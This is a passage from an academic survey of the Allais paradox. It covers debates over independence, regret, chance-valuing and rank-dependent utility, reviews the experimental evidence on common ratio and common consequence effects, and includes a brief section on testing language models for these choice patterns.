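Later economists mostly used these choices as evidence about behaviour, but Mongin shows that Allais meant them as an argument about rationality. At a conference on risk in Paris in May 1952, most supporters of expected utility already conceded that it did not describe real people well. Allais questioned whether a rational person had to follow it.

Allais thought rationality required only three things: a consistent ordering of the options, the use of objective probabilities where they exist, and a preference for better chances of better prizes. Choosing A and D satisfies all three. He also proposed what he called an experimental definition of rationality, based on studying the behavior of people generally regarded as rational. He expected very prudent people to choose A and D.

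One of his reasons was that A guarantees a large sum, so a prudent person may refuse even a small chance of losing it. Neither C nor D guarantees anything, so the same person may reasonably compare them by a standard that tolerates more risk, such as expected value.

Allais also argued that the chances in a lottery can complement one another. A person may value eleven chances in a hundred of winning a million differently when the other 89 also pay a million than when they pay nothing. Samuelson had denied that the parts of a lottery could interact this way, because only one result ever happens. But certainty is a property of all the possible results together, so a person can value it without imagining that two of them will both happen. Mongin considers the complementarity argument more general than the argument from certainty, since it does not need a certain prize, though people are less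 likely to reason that way while choosing.

Broome (1985), in *A mistaken argument against the expected utility theory of rationality*, found a mathematical error in one of Allais's arguments. The contradiction between the two inequalities above does not depend on that argument.

### Savage's table of tickets

Around the time of the conference, Allais put one or more such problems to Leonard Savage, whose answers violated his own theory. Savage replied in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He admitted that he had been drawn to the equivalents of A and D, with prizes half as large, and then restated the problem as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets.

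| Ticket drawn | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | nothing | 1 million | nothing |
| 2–11 | 1 million | 5 million | 1 million | 5 million |
| 12–100 | 1 million | 1 million | nothing | nothing |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 is drawn, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D, so Savage ignored those tickets. On the other eleven, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. He preferred the sure million to ten chances in eleven of 5 million, so he kept A and switched from D to C. He considered the switch the correction of an error. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) point out in *Counterfactual Desirability* that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey was satisfied with this explanation.

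The table makes it easy to compare the options ticket by ticket, as the sure-thing principle requires. But Allais's prudent person cares that A pays a million on every ticket, which only the whole column shows. Someone who values that has no obvious reason to ignore tickets 12 to 100. Savage's change of mind shows that the principle can persuade a thoughtful person, but others may reflect and keep their original choices. Mongin reports that Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson found such people in a 1979 study.

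Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, observe that the table also specifies what each option would pay on the same draw, whereas Allais's lotteries specify only probabilities. If C and D used separate draws, C would have paid a million in 11 per cent of the cases where D paid nothing. In the table, C pays a million on only one of D's 90 losing tickets. The difference matters to anyone who compares what they got with what they could have had.

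### Describing the outcomes more finely

Some defenders of expected utility accept A and D as reasonable but deny that the pair violates independence. They say that winning nothing with B is a different outcome from winning nothing with D, and a worse one, because it brings regret at having passed up a certain million. *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (Mongin and Baccelli 2020) describes Richard Bradley's 2017 book *Decision Theory with a Human Face* as largely endorsing this strategy.

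If 0* denotes this worse outcome, with u(0) = 0 and u(1m) = 1, then choosing D over C requires u(5m) > 1.1, and choosing A over B requires u(0*) < 11 − 10 u(5m). If u(5m) is 1.2, u(0*) must be below −1, so the regret must lower utility by more than a million raises it. With square-root utility, u(5m) is about 2.24, and the regret must lower utility by more than eleven times that amount. Distinguishing outcomes more finely can therefore remove the contradiction, but a person who cares a good deal about the extra four million needs extreme regret to choose A.

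Redescribing the outcomes can be natural. Baccelli and Mongin discuss an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which someone offered three pieces of cake takes the middle-sized one, but takes the smallest when the largest is not on offer. These choices look inconsistent if the outcomes are just pieces of cake, but make sense if the person thinks it rude to take the largest piece.

Redescribing outcomes in this way risks excusing almost any preference. If someone prefers a 10 per cent chance of a prize to a 20 per cent chance of the same prize, we could say that winning against longer odds is a better outcome. If we label every outcome with the lottery that produced it, no two lotteries share an outcome, and we can choose utilities to fit any complete and transitive ranking of a finite set of lotteries. Howard Raiffa considered redescribing Allais's outcomes in 1968 and complained that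 "no longer is zero the same as zero".

### When two outcomes may count as different

John Broome responded by limiting redescription. He argued that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Losing with B may be worse than losing with D because it brings painful regret, and few people would call it irrational to avoid pain. If two losing tickets differ only in colour, and the person has no reason to care about colour, they lead to the same outcome.

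Under Broome's rule, independence can rule out a preference only once we have decided what it is rational to care about, and the axioms alone do not settle that. Baccelli and Mongin also find the rule ambiguous, because "rational" might mean only that the preference fits the person's other attitudes, or that the preference is itself justified.

Another problem, raised by the philosopher James Dreier, is that an observer can invent an unusual preference that would make someone's choices consistent, when the person may not have that preference and may have made a mistake. Under a rule that Lara Buchak draws from Dreier's work, two outcomes therefore count as different only when the agent actually prefers one to the other. We could ask Sen's cake-eater about manners, but it is harder to ask someone who chose A and D whether getting nothing on ticket 1 is a different outcome under B than under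 D. They might say that they feared regret, but we would still not know how large the regret is or which outcomes it affects.

Baccelli and Mongin object that the usual redescription is also incomplete. Regret should affect A too, because on tickets 2 to 11 the person gets 1 million when they could have had 5 million. Once we include every regret, the choice depends on how the regrets compare in strength.

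### Working regret out in full

The decision theorist David Bell proposed a formula for regret in 1982. If the chosen option pays y and the other would have paid z, the version Koch and colleagues use assigns the result a value of

y + 1 − e^(−λ(y − z)),

where λ is a positive number. The added term is positive when the chosen option did better and negative when it did worse, and it grows much faster on the negative side.

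To apply the formula to the common ratio problem, we need the probability of each pair of payments. If the lotteries use independent draws, these are as follows.

| The $4,000 lottery pays | The $3,000 lottery pays | Probability in the first choice | Probability in the second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $3,000 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| $4,000 | nothing | 0 | 0.15 |
| nothing | $3,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
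| nothing | nothing | 0 | 0.60 |

With λ = 0.003, the sure $3,000 has an expected value of about 2,985 after subtracting regret, and the 80 per cent chance of $4,000 has one of about 1,580. In the second choice, the 20 per cent chance of $4,000 scores about −820 and the 25 per cent chance of $3,000 about −23,700. The formula therefore reproduces the usual answers, but it does so by treating a missed $4,000 as being as bad as a loss of about $163,000. Even the smallest λ that works, about 0.0023, makes missing $4,000 as bad as losing more than $10,000.

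The result also depends on independent draws. Suppose instead that a single draw from 100 tickets settles both lotteries in the second choice, with tickets 1 to 20 winning in both and tickets 21 to 25 winning only the $3,000. The advantage of one option over the other, including regret, is then exactly a quarter of what it would be in the first choice if a single draw settled that one too, so the reversal disappears.

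Baccelli and Mongin object that regret cannot explain the Allais choices in Savage's table. Within each choice, the options differ only on tickets 1 to 11, where the possible regrets are the same in both choices. A theory that compares options ticket by ticket therefore implies choosing A and C or B and D, but never A and D.

Disappointment depends on how a prize compares with what the same lottery could have paid on other tickets. Winning nothing falls 1.39 million short of the expected value of B, but only 0.5 million short of the expected value of D. Under a theory of disappointment, A and D can therefore be the better choices, but the theory violates the sure-thing principle because it compares prizes across tickets. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that a worked-out theory of these feelings can preserve either the sure-thing principle or the choice of A and D, but not both.

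A defender could reply that the principle should apply to the finer outcomes, which include the regret or disappointment. The principle then survives, but Baccelli and Mongin regard this as a trivial success. B and D no longer have the same outcome on ticket 1, so the principle no longer links the two choices and does nothing to explain them. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would keep the simple averaging rule and restrict the utility function instead. For instance, one could specify how the utility of winning nothing falls as the rejected prize grows. Such restrictions would let the theory make predictions again, though Schwarz concedes that a utility function for material goods alone, with a different rule for combining utilities, may be more convenient for some purposes.

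### Axioms for counterfactual utility

Koch and colleagues formalize this approach. They define an outcome as the option chosen together with what *every* available option would have paid, and a *counterfactual utility* as a utility function over such outcomes. If preferences over probability distributions on these outcomes satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, they have an expected utility representation by the same theorem as before.

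The common ratio choices do not violate independence in this larger space. With independent draws, the second choice still contains a one-sixteenth share of the first, but the remaining fifteen-sixteenths differ between the options. The remainder for the $4,000 option includes "I took the $4,000 lottery, it paid, and the other would not have", while the remainder for the $3,000 option includes "I took the $3,000 lottery, it lost, and the other would have paid". Independence applies only when both options are mixed with the *same* third lottery, so it does not require the choices to match.

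This partly answers the charge of emptiness, because Koch and colleagues fix the extra information in advance rather than adding a new label whenever a choice causes trouble. Independence can still fail in the larger space. For example, Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil suggested comparing the options' survival *probabilities* before applying the utility function, and Koch and colleagues show that this violates independence even there. Adding an axiom that what the other options would have paid is irrelevant leads back to ordinary utility.

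The extended theory requires the agent to rank even distributions that no real choice could produce, including those of a policy based on advance knowledge of what every option will pay. Cycles can also reappear if we look only at the lotteries on offer. Suppose lottery A pays 2, 4 or 9, lottery B pays 1, 6 or 8, and lottery C pays 3, 5 or 7, with each lottery's payoffs equally likely, and the agent cares only about doing better than the alternative. With independent draws, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. Koch and colleagues reply that A compared with B is a different object from A compared with C, so transitivity holds in the larger space. That answers the formal objection, but the pairwise comparisons still give no ranking to someone who must pick one of the three.

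The axioms do not guarantee sensible utilities either. In an example from Gelman and Mikhaeil, a person must play Russian roulette with a 1/6 or a 1/7 chance of death. A counterfactual utility can rank the more dangerous gun higher if it gives half as much credit when the safer gun saves a life as when the other gun does. Koch and colleagues answer that the same numbers could be reasonable elsewhere. For example, a judge might give less weight to the crimes that cash bail prevents than to those it causes. As with ordinary utility, whether the numbers make sense depends on the outcomes they are assigned to.

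### Valuing the chances themselves

A person may also care about the chances themselves as well as the result. Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, imagine a mountaineer who wants to avoid death and injury but would find a climb without danger worthless. Bradley and Stefánsson also describe two patients with equal claims to one kidney. Many people would rather toss a coin, for the sake of fairness, than give the kidney to either patient outright. Ordinary expected utility cannot allow this strict preference, because the average of two utilities never exceeds both.

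On the orthodox view, which Stefánsson and Bradley call *Chance Instrumentalism*, a chance is valuable only because of the result it may bring about. This view implies a thesis they call *Chance Neutrality*, that once we know what happened, the chance it had of happening should not matter. To see what this assumption does, let V(x, L) be the value of getting x from lottery L. If the agent's degrees of belief match the known chances, the value of the lottery is

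V(L) = Σ p(x) V(x, L).

Under Chance Neutrality, V(x, L) equals V(x), and the formula becomes expected utility. Without Chance Neutrality, the value of a prize can depend on the chances that produced it.

In Allais's problem, suppose u(0) = 0, u(1m) = 1 and u(5m) = 1.2. A is worth 1 and B is worth 1.01, so valuing the certainty of A at slightly more than 0.01 is enough to make A better. D still beats C by 0.12 to 0.11. Valuing certainty this much seems much milder than the regret worth more than a million that the same utilities required earlier, but a small bonus received for certain has the same effect on the average as a large penalty with a 1 per cent chance.

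Stefánsson and Bradley cite a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin as evidence that the curvature of utility cannot explain every cautious choice. Suppose someone would refuse, at any level of wealth, an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. If a concave utility for money explains every refusal, this person must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining *any* amount. That second refusal seems absurd, even though the first seems reasonable. Some people may not refuse the small bet at every level of wealth, so the example does not cover everyone who is cautious about small sums.

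Stefánsson and Bradley present their proposal as a principled form of redescription, since chances are the only thing it adds. But if V(x, L) can vary freely with L, the formula can reproduce any ranking that has a numerical representation, because we could give every prize in a lottery the value we want the lottery to have. To rule anything out, the theory must limit how chances affect value. Stefánsson and Bradley also acknowledge that rejecting Chance Neutrality does not by itself refute independence.

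A reward defined on histories can represent some of these attitudes but not others. Suppose chance sends an agent to one of two rooms, with A and B on offer in the first and C and D in the second. Leaving the first room with nothing and leaving the second with nothing are different histories, so the reward can make the first worse, and the best policy can then choose A in the first room and D in the second. The reward can also depend on what a rejected option would have paid, if the agent observes it. But the reward gives a history the same number however likely the policy was to produce it, so it cannot make success more valuable merely because the policy was unlikely to achieve it.

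### Levi's explanation

According to Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, the philosopher Isaac Levi kept the independence axiom and explained the Allais choices by dropping a different one, the assumption that any two options are comparable.

Suppose an agent has several utility functions, all with u(0) = 0 and u(5m) = 1, because it cannot settle on a value for u(1m) between 0.85 and 0.95. At 0.85, B is better than A and D is better than C. At 0.95, both comparisons go the other way. The agent therefore has no settled preference in either choice and may take either option in each, so choosing A and D does not reverse a preference.

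This account also permits B and C, so it does not explain why a prudent person would choose A and D. A further rule could explain it. For example, the agent might take the option with the higher guaranteed minimum, and the one with the higher expected payout if the minimums are equal. The agent would then choose A, which guarantees a million, and D, which has the higher expected payout. But this rule applies only where the agent has no preference. Someone who firmly prefers A to B and D to C still violates independence.

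## How often people and language models make these choices

In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 common ratio problem, 80 per cent of subjects took the certain $3,000 in the first choice and 65 per cent took the 20 per cent chance of $4,000 in the second, according to *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026). At least 45 per cent must therefore have given both answers. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) reports that the raw data are lost, so the exact share is unknown.

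Kahneman and Tversky also ran a version of Allais's original problem, with prizes of 2,400 and 2,500 Israeli pounds. Of 75 subjects, 58.7 per cent chose the equivalents of Allais's A and D, and none made the opposite reversal. The money was hypothetical, as in the other early experiments. Researchers first tested the Allais choices with small real payments at the end of the 1980s, when most economists already regarded the effect as well established.

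### Two re-analyses of the experiments

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko collected and reanalysed the data from later experiments. The paper just mentioned covers the common ratio effect, and a companion paper, *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (2022), covers the common consequence effect. An experiment shows the usual effect if significantly more people reverse their preference in Allais's direction than in the opposite direction.

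| | Common consequence | Common ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 29 | 39 |
| Experimental designs | 81 | 143 |
| Pairs of choices | 8,947 | 14,909 |
| Designs with the usual effect | 38 (46.9%) | 85 (59.4%) |
| Designs with no effect | 27 (33.3%) | 43 (30.1%) |
| Designs with the reverse effect | 16 (19.8%) | 15 (10.5%) |

These counts do not measure how many people violate expected utility, since an effect can be statistically significant and still rare. In a 1989 experiment with prizes in the millions, 43.6 per cent of 236 people made the usual reversal and 6.8 per cent made the opposite one. In a 2012 laboratory experiment with small prizes, only 4 of 79 people with hypothetical payments and 6 of 74 with real payments reversed in either direction. The usual reversals significantly outnumbered the others, but Blavatskyy and colleagues observe that a theory that fits nine people in ten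 does very well.

The common consequence effect is most likely when the prizes are large and hypothetical, the middle prize is close to the highest, and the experimenter states each lottery as a simple list of probabilities rather than in several stages. It tends to reverse when the risky option takes probability from the middle prize and divides it equally between the best and worst outcomes. Allais moved 10 percentage points to the best outcome and only 1 to the worst, so the chances of winning in his second choice, 11 and 10 per cent, look almost the same. If he had divided 20 points equally, the second choice would be between a 20 per cent chance of the middle prize and a 10 per cent chance of the highest, and the difference would be hard to ignore.

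The common ratio effect depends on similar conditions and on how far the experimenter scales down the probabilities. In a 2019 experiment in the data set, Leland and colleagues offered people a choice between $30 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $40, and then multiplied both chances of winning by a common factor. They used two formats, classified in the re-analysis as simple probabilities and frequencies. The table shows how many of 137 people reversed their preference.

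| Factor | Simple format: usual reversal | Simple format: opposite | Frequency format: usual reversal | Frequency format: opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 24 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.50 | 36 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 54 | 2 | 11 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 87 | 2 | 41 | 7 |

Changing the size of the smaller prize can reverse the effect. In a 2010 experiment by Blavatskyy, 93 people chose between a sure amount and a 75 per cent chance of $40, and then between the same prizes with each chance divided by three. When the smaller prize was $35, 14 people switched from it to the $40 prize, which is the usual pattern, and 6 switched the other way. When it was $15, the numbers were 5 and 31. Only 8 people had chosen the sure $15, so few could switch in the usual direction.

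Researchers have often tested these effects with the probabilities that made them famous. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) found that 48 of 143 common ratio designs used Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities and 34 of 81 common consequence designs used Allais's. In the common ratio designs, the share of people choosing the safer option fell between the first choice and the second by 30 percentage points with the classic probabilities and by 19 with others. In the common consequence designs, it fell by 17 points with Allais's probabilities but rose by 3 points on average with others.

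### How errors can look like a preference

People often answer the same question differently on different occasions, and such errors can produce a common ratio effect even if everyone's underlying preferences satisfy expected utility. Dividing all the chances of winning by four also divides the difference in expected utility between the options by four. If people's errors in comparing the options stay the same size, they will make more mistakes when the chances are smaller.

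Suppose, as the common logit model does, that the odds of choosing an option grow exponentially with its advantage in expected utility. Someone who takes the sure $3,000 with odds of 4 to 1, or 80 per cent of the time, will take the 25 per cent chance of $3,000 with odds of only 4^¼ to 1, or 59 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, this person makes the usual reversal 33 per cent of the time and the opposite one 12 per cent of the time, even though their utility function stays the same.

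Echenique and Tserenjigmid doubt that this is the right way to add errors to expected utility, because it attaches a separate error to each lottery. The ranking a person acts on at any moment then violates independence, and the person may even choose a lottery that is worse in every respect. They prefer a model by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, in which the utility function varies. A person may value $3,000 more highly on some days than on others, but they maximise expected utility each day. Dividing the chances by four then leaves each day's choice unchanged, so the safer option should be equally popular in both choices. But people seem to make more errors when options are close in value, and McGranaghan and colleagues found that errors affected the scaled-down choice more than the original one.

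Echenique and Tserenjigmid therefore recommend a stricter test, which counts an effect only if the majority option differs between the two choices. In the example above, the person takes the safer option more than half the time in both choices, so the test correctly finds no violation. By this standard, 41 per cent of the 143 designs show the common ratio effect and 7 per cent show its reverse.

A mixed population can fail even this test when everyone in it satisfies expected utility. Suppose 80 per cent of people slightly prefer the safer options and, as the logit model allows, choose them 73 per cent of the time in the first problem and 56 per cent in the second. The other 20 per cent strongly prefer the gambles and almost always choose them. The safer option then receives 58 per cent of all choices in the first problem but only 45 per cent in the second.

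Kahneman and Tversky's result is too large for this explanation. Only 35 per cent of their subjects chose the 25 per cent chance of $3,000. Under the logit model, at most about 50 per cent could then have chosen the sure $3,000, whatever the mixture of expected-utility preferences among them. In the experiment, 80 per cent chose it.

Even those figures are consistent with a looser assumption about errors, that people choose the option they prefer at least half the time. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer the safer option in both choices and the rest prefer the riskier one. In the first choice, if the 60 per cent never err and the rest choose at random, 80 per cent take the sure $3,000. In the second, if the 60 per cent choose at random and the rest take the safer option one time in eight, 35 per cent take the safer option.

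Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated choices by an agent that strongly violates expected utility. A test this permissive detected the violation in only 3 of 10,000 simulations, while the majority test detected it in 9,727.

### Asking for values instead of choices

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid the problem by asking 900 people online to name amounts of money. For example, one task asked what sure amount is as good as an 80 per cent chance of $30. The other asked what amount, received with a 25 per cent chance, is as good as a 20 per cent chance of $30. Under expected utility, the two amounts are the same. A person with a common ratio preference names a larger amount in the second task, because the gamble seems better when the alternative is no longer certain.

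The valuations showed no systematic common ratio preference. The same people also made ordinary choices, which the study used to show how errors can create the common ratio effect in people who have no such preference. Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied their majority test to those choices and found the usual effect in 10 per cent of the problems and its reverse in another 10 per cent.

Their main objection is that errors can bias valuations too. For example, someone with square-root utility values an 80 per cent chance of $30 at $19.20. If an error adds or subtracts 0.4 units of utility, the person names $22.87 or $15.85, for an average of $19.36. If all the chances are multiplied by 0.4, the same error has two and a half times the effect, so the person names $28.96 or $11.44, for an average of $20.20. The averages differ even though the person satisfies expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid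 prove that, with the right degree of risk aversion and the right errors, expected utility is compatible with any pair of positive average valuations for gambles like this one.

In this example, the bias makes the common ratio effect appear where there is none, but the 2024 study found no effect. Biased averages could hide a real effect only if the bias ran in the opposite direction, for example because errors were much larger in the task with the sure amount. The study also compared how many people gave a higher value in each task. This comparison does not depend on how the utility function curves, but it can mislead if a person's errors in the two tasks are correlated in an uneven way.

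Shubatt and Yang (2026), in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, found strong evidence that valuations are biased in general. They asked 252 people to value pairs of lotteries with the same expected value, such as a 2 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $3. When people stated the value as an amount of money to be won with a 20 per cent chance, they valued the 2 per cent chance of $30 more highly on average. When they stated it as a chance of winning $30, they valued the 20 per cent chance of $3 more highly. Shubatt and Yang attribute these reversals to the difficulty of comparing a lottery with prices that are very unlike it. But in their model the two tasks of the 2024 study are equally difficult, so the difference between the answers is still informative.

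Researchers can also separate preferences from errors by repeating each choice many times and recording how long people take. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich make each of 18 choices between two lotteries 11 times. In the pairs that tested the two effects, students chose the same option all 11 times in only 42 per cent of cases.

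People choose faster when one option is clearly better, so a few slow choices of the gamble among many quick choices of the sure amount suggest that the gamble choices were mistakes. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues infer that a student prefers one option only if, within any given time, the student had chosen it at least as often as the other. If so, every model in a wide class that fits the data assigns that option a higher utility, whatever the distribution of errors. The method identified a preference in 89 per cent of cases.

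| Test | Students with both preferences identified | Preferred the risky option when the alternative was certain | Preferred it when neither option was certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ratio 1 | 94 | 8.5% | 60.6% |
| Common ratio 2 | 95 | 11.6% | 65.3% |
| Common ratio 3 | 97 | 14.4% | 51.5% |
| Common consequence 1 | 84 | 36.9% | 52.4% |
| Common consequence 2 | 90 | 33.3% | 31.1% |
| Common consequence 3 | 93 | 34.4% | 52.7% |

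The differences are significant in every test except the second common consequence test, so the experiment shows that some people really have these preferences and that errors alone do not explain the common ratio effect. It is weaker evidence of how common the preferences are, because it used only a few problems. In one of them, people chose between 16 Swiss francs for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 21, and then between a 25 per cent chance of 16 and a 20 per cent chance of 21. These are the same probabilities as in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment.

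### Both effects across many problems

In a 2026 paper, McGranaghan and colleagues returned to the question with 2,102 participants and 20 combinations of probabilities. They linked the two effects with three comparisons built from the same prizes. In each, participants stated how large the prize H had to be for the risky option to be as good as the safe one. The amounts below are averages for one combination.

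| Comparison | Safe option | Risky option | Average H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $15 for certain | 50% chance of H | $38 |
| Scaled-down | 20% chance of $15 | 10% chance of H | $33 |
| Mixed | $15 for certain | 10% chance of H, 80% chance of $15 | $29 |

Expected utility requires the same H in all three rows, and H is $30 for someone who cares only about expected value. A higher H means more reluctance to take the risk. Participants were more reluctant in the original comparison than in the scaled-down one, which is the common ratio effect. They were less reluctant in the mixed comparison than in the scaled-down one, which is the opposite of the common consequence effect. They also liked mixing the sure $15 with the gamble. On average, they found the gamble as good as the sure $15 when the prize was $38, but the mixed option needed a prize of only $29 to match the sure $15.

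The common ratio effect depended mainly on the scaling factor. It was largest at a factor of 0.1 and disappeared at 0.5 and 0.8. The common consequence effect depended on the gamble's chance of winning. It was small and in the usual direction when this chance was 80 or 90 per cent, but strong and reversed when it was 30 or 50 per cent. With probabilities close to the classic ones, both effects appeared in their usual direction, which helps to explain why they had seemed so general. Participants also made ordinary choices between the same options, and these showed the same patterns.

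Individuals varied a great deal. Only 21 per cent of the sets of valuations showed both the common ratio effect and the common consequence effect in the usual direction. The most common pattern, at 14.6 per cent, was a common ratio effect with a reverse common consequence effect and a preference for mixtures. McGranaghan and colleagues asked for some valuations twice and used the repeated answers to estimate that real differences between people explained about 31 per cent of the variation in the measured common ratio effect. Errors explained the rest, so one person's answers to one pair of questions are weak evidence of what that person prefers.

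### The upside potential model

None of the leading theories that McGranaghan and colleagues examined, including the standard versions of probability weighting, allows this most common pattern. They therefore proposed a model in which people care about the overall chance of winning *something* as well as about what they might win. If q(x) is the probability of outcome x, the value of a lottery is

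Σ q(x)u(x) + (total chance of winning) × (Σ q(x)v(x), summed over the winning outcomes).

The first term is ordinary expected utility. The second multiplies the chance of winning by an expected valuation of the winnings, which uses its own function v. In these experiments, any positive payment counts as a win.

A mixture can be better than both of its parts. Suppose u(x) = x, v(15) = 40 and v(38) = 144. The sure $15 is worth 15 + 1 × 40 = 55. A 50 per cent chance of $38 is also worth 55, since 19 + 0.5 × 72 = 55. A mixture with a 10 per cent chance of $38 and an 80 per cent chance of $15 has an expected value of 15.8 and a 90 per cent chance of winning something, so it is worth 15.8 + 0.9 × (14.4 + 32), or about 57.6. It raises the chance of winning from the gamble's 50 per cent to 90 per cent, and it offers a chance of a larger prize than the sure $15.

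If v(29) is about 126 and v(33) is 130, the model reproduces all three averages in the table above. With these values, v rises steeply between $15 and $29 and levels off afterwards. McGranaghan and colleagues found a similar S-shape when they estimated v from all their average valuations. If v were instead proportional to the prize and fitted the $38, the model would still predict a common ratio effect, but it would put the prize in the mixed comparison at about $37 instead of $29.

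The model allows 7 of the 13 patterns possible without cycles, and these cover an estimated 81 per cent of the participants' underlying preferences. But McGranaghan and colleagues designed it after seeing the data, and they present it as a starting point. Another limitation is that it can reproduce the common ratio effect that earlier experiments found between options of equal expected value only if u is convex. Applying the model to other settings would require a rule for which outcomes count as wins. Because the second term multiplies probabilities together, no choice of utilities for the outcomes could turn the model into expected utility.

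### Whether the choices are mistakes

A stable pattern of choice may still be a mistake, as Savage decided about his own answers to Allais. The economist Ryan Oprea argued in 2024 that many apparent attitudes to risk come from the difficulty of the calculation. He used tasks that look like lotteries but pay the lottery's average for certain. In a riskless version of Kahneman and Tversky's problem, the 80 per cent chance of $4,000 would pay $3,200, so anyone who chose $3,000 would give up $200. Oprea found that people made the same kinds of choices in the riskless tasks as with real lotteries. He concluded that we can probably learn little about what is good for people from theories built to explain these patterns.

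Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) tested this argument in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, using experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. People often mistook the riskless tasks for lotteries. When the instructions stressed that there was no risk, or when the analysis included only tasks that people had understood, the common ratio effect remained strong for lotteries but became much weaker in the riskless tasks. Most of the similarity therefore seems to come from confusion about the riskless tasks, which undermines the inference from mistakes in those tasks to mistakes in choices between lotteries.

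Bernheim and colleagues also looked for other signs of error and found that misunderstanding of the lotteries did not explain the common ratio effect. But the same check missed many choices in the riskless tasks that were plainly worse than the alternative, so it could have missed mistakes about lotteries too. Contrary to Oprea's argument, people's confidence in their decisions implied that choices *without* the common ratio effect were more likely to be mistakes. But low confidence is hard to interpret, because people often reported it when they were unsure whether they would win or when the options seemed almost equally good. None of these methods involves asking people whether they accept the independence axiom, so they cannot show how many would revise their choices as Savage did.

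### Testing language models

Errors complicate tests of language models too, because a model usually picks its reply at random from a probability distribution. When the reply is a single word naming one of two options, a researcher can often read the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from repeated questions. If the model is then set to always give its most likely answer, the result is the same as the majority test, since it would give that answer more than half the time.

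The order of the options can produce a false reversal. Suppose a model's log-odds of choosing the safer option are 0.5 in both of Kahneman and Tversky's choices, plus 1 if the prompt lists that option first and minus 1 if it lists it second. If the safer option is listed first in one choice and second in the other, the model picks it 82 per cent of the time in the former and 38 per cent in the latter, close to the human figures of 80 and 35. Asking each question in both orders and averaging the log-odds gives 0.5 for both choices, and the reversal disappears. The classic problems are also a poor test on their own, because a model may have learned the usual answers from the many textbooks and articles that include them. Problems with new prizes and a wide range of probabilities would be more informative, as they were with people.

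## Theories that weight outcomes by their rank

An obvious way to relax expected utility is to replace each probability p with a weight π(p) and score a lottery by Σ π(p)u(x). Psychologists experimented with such weights from the 1940s. Kahneman and Tversky built them into *prospect theory*, their 1979 account of how people choose between gambles, and used them to explain the Allais choices. But scoring lotteries this way can rank one lottery above another that is better in every respect.

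### Why separate weights fail

Suppose π(p) = √p and utility equals money. Lottery X pays $100 with probability 0.1, $99 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Lottery Y pays $100 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Y has the same chance of winning and never pays a smaller prize, but X scores √0.1 × 100 + √0.1 × 99 ≈ 62.9 and Y scores √0.2 × 100 ≈ 44.7.

This violates *stochastic dominance*, the principle that one lottery is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of payment and a higher chance of reaching some level. The two small chances in X have a combined weight of 0.63, but the single 20 per cent chance in Y has a weight of only 0.45. Sarver (2024) points out in *Responses to Puzzles* that a lottery's score also depends on how it is described. If we wrote Y as two separate 10 per cent chances of $100, it would score 63.2.

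Giving unlikely prizes too little weight causes the opposite problem. With π(p) = p², a 40 per cent chance of $100 and a 40 per cent chance of $99 together score 31.8. Cutting the $100 prize to $99 raises the score to 63.4, because the gamble becomes a single 80 per cent chance of $99. Wakker (1989) explains in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance* that the argument is general. If an increasing weighting function is not a straight line, there are two probabilities whose weights do not add up to the weight of their sum, and this leads to a violation of stochastic dominance.

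Kahneman and Tversky knew of the problem and assumed that people discard obviously dominated options before applying the formula. This stops the agent from choosing X over Y but can create a cycle. A sure $50 scores 50, which is between the scores of X and Y, so the agent prefers X to the $50 and the $50 to Y. When offered X and Y together, it discards X as dominated and takes Y.

### Quiggin's repair

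The economist John Quiggin proposed a different use of weights in 1982. He called the theory anticipated utility, and most economists now call it *rank-dependent utility*. List the outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the chance of getting xᵢ *or anything better*. The value of the lottery is

V = u(x₁) + w(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + w(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)],

where the weighting function w increases from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. The agent is sure of at least the worst outcome, so its utility counts in full. Each step up to a better outcome then counts according to the chance of getting at least that far. If w(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility.

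Collecting the terms gives the best outcome a weight of w(Pₙ) and every other outcome a weight of w(Pᵢ) − w(Pᵢ₊₁). These weights add up to 1, but they depend on an outcome's rank as well as its probability. For example, if w(p) = p² and three outcomes are equally likely, the worst has a weight of 5/9, the middle one 3/9 and the best 1/9.

The formula respects stochastic dominance because improving a lottery never lowers the chance of getting at least a given amount. With w(p) = √p, X is now worth √0.2 × 99 + √0.1 × 1 ≈ 44.6, slightly less than Y at 44.7.

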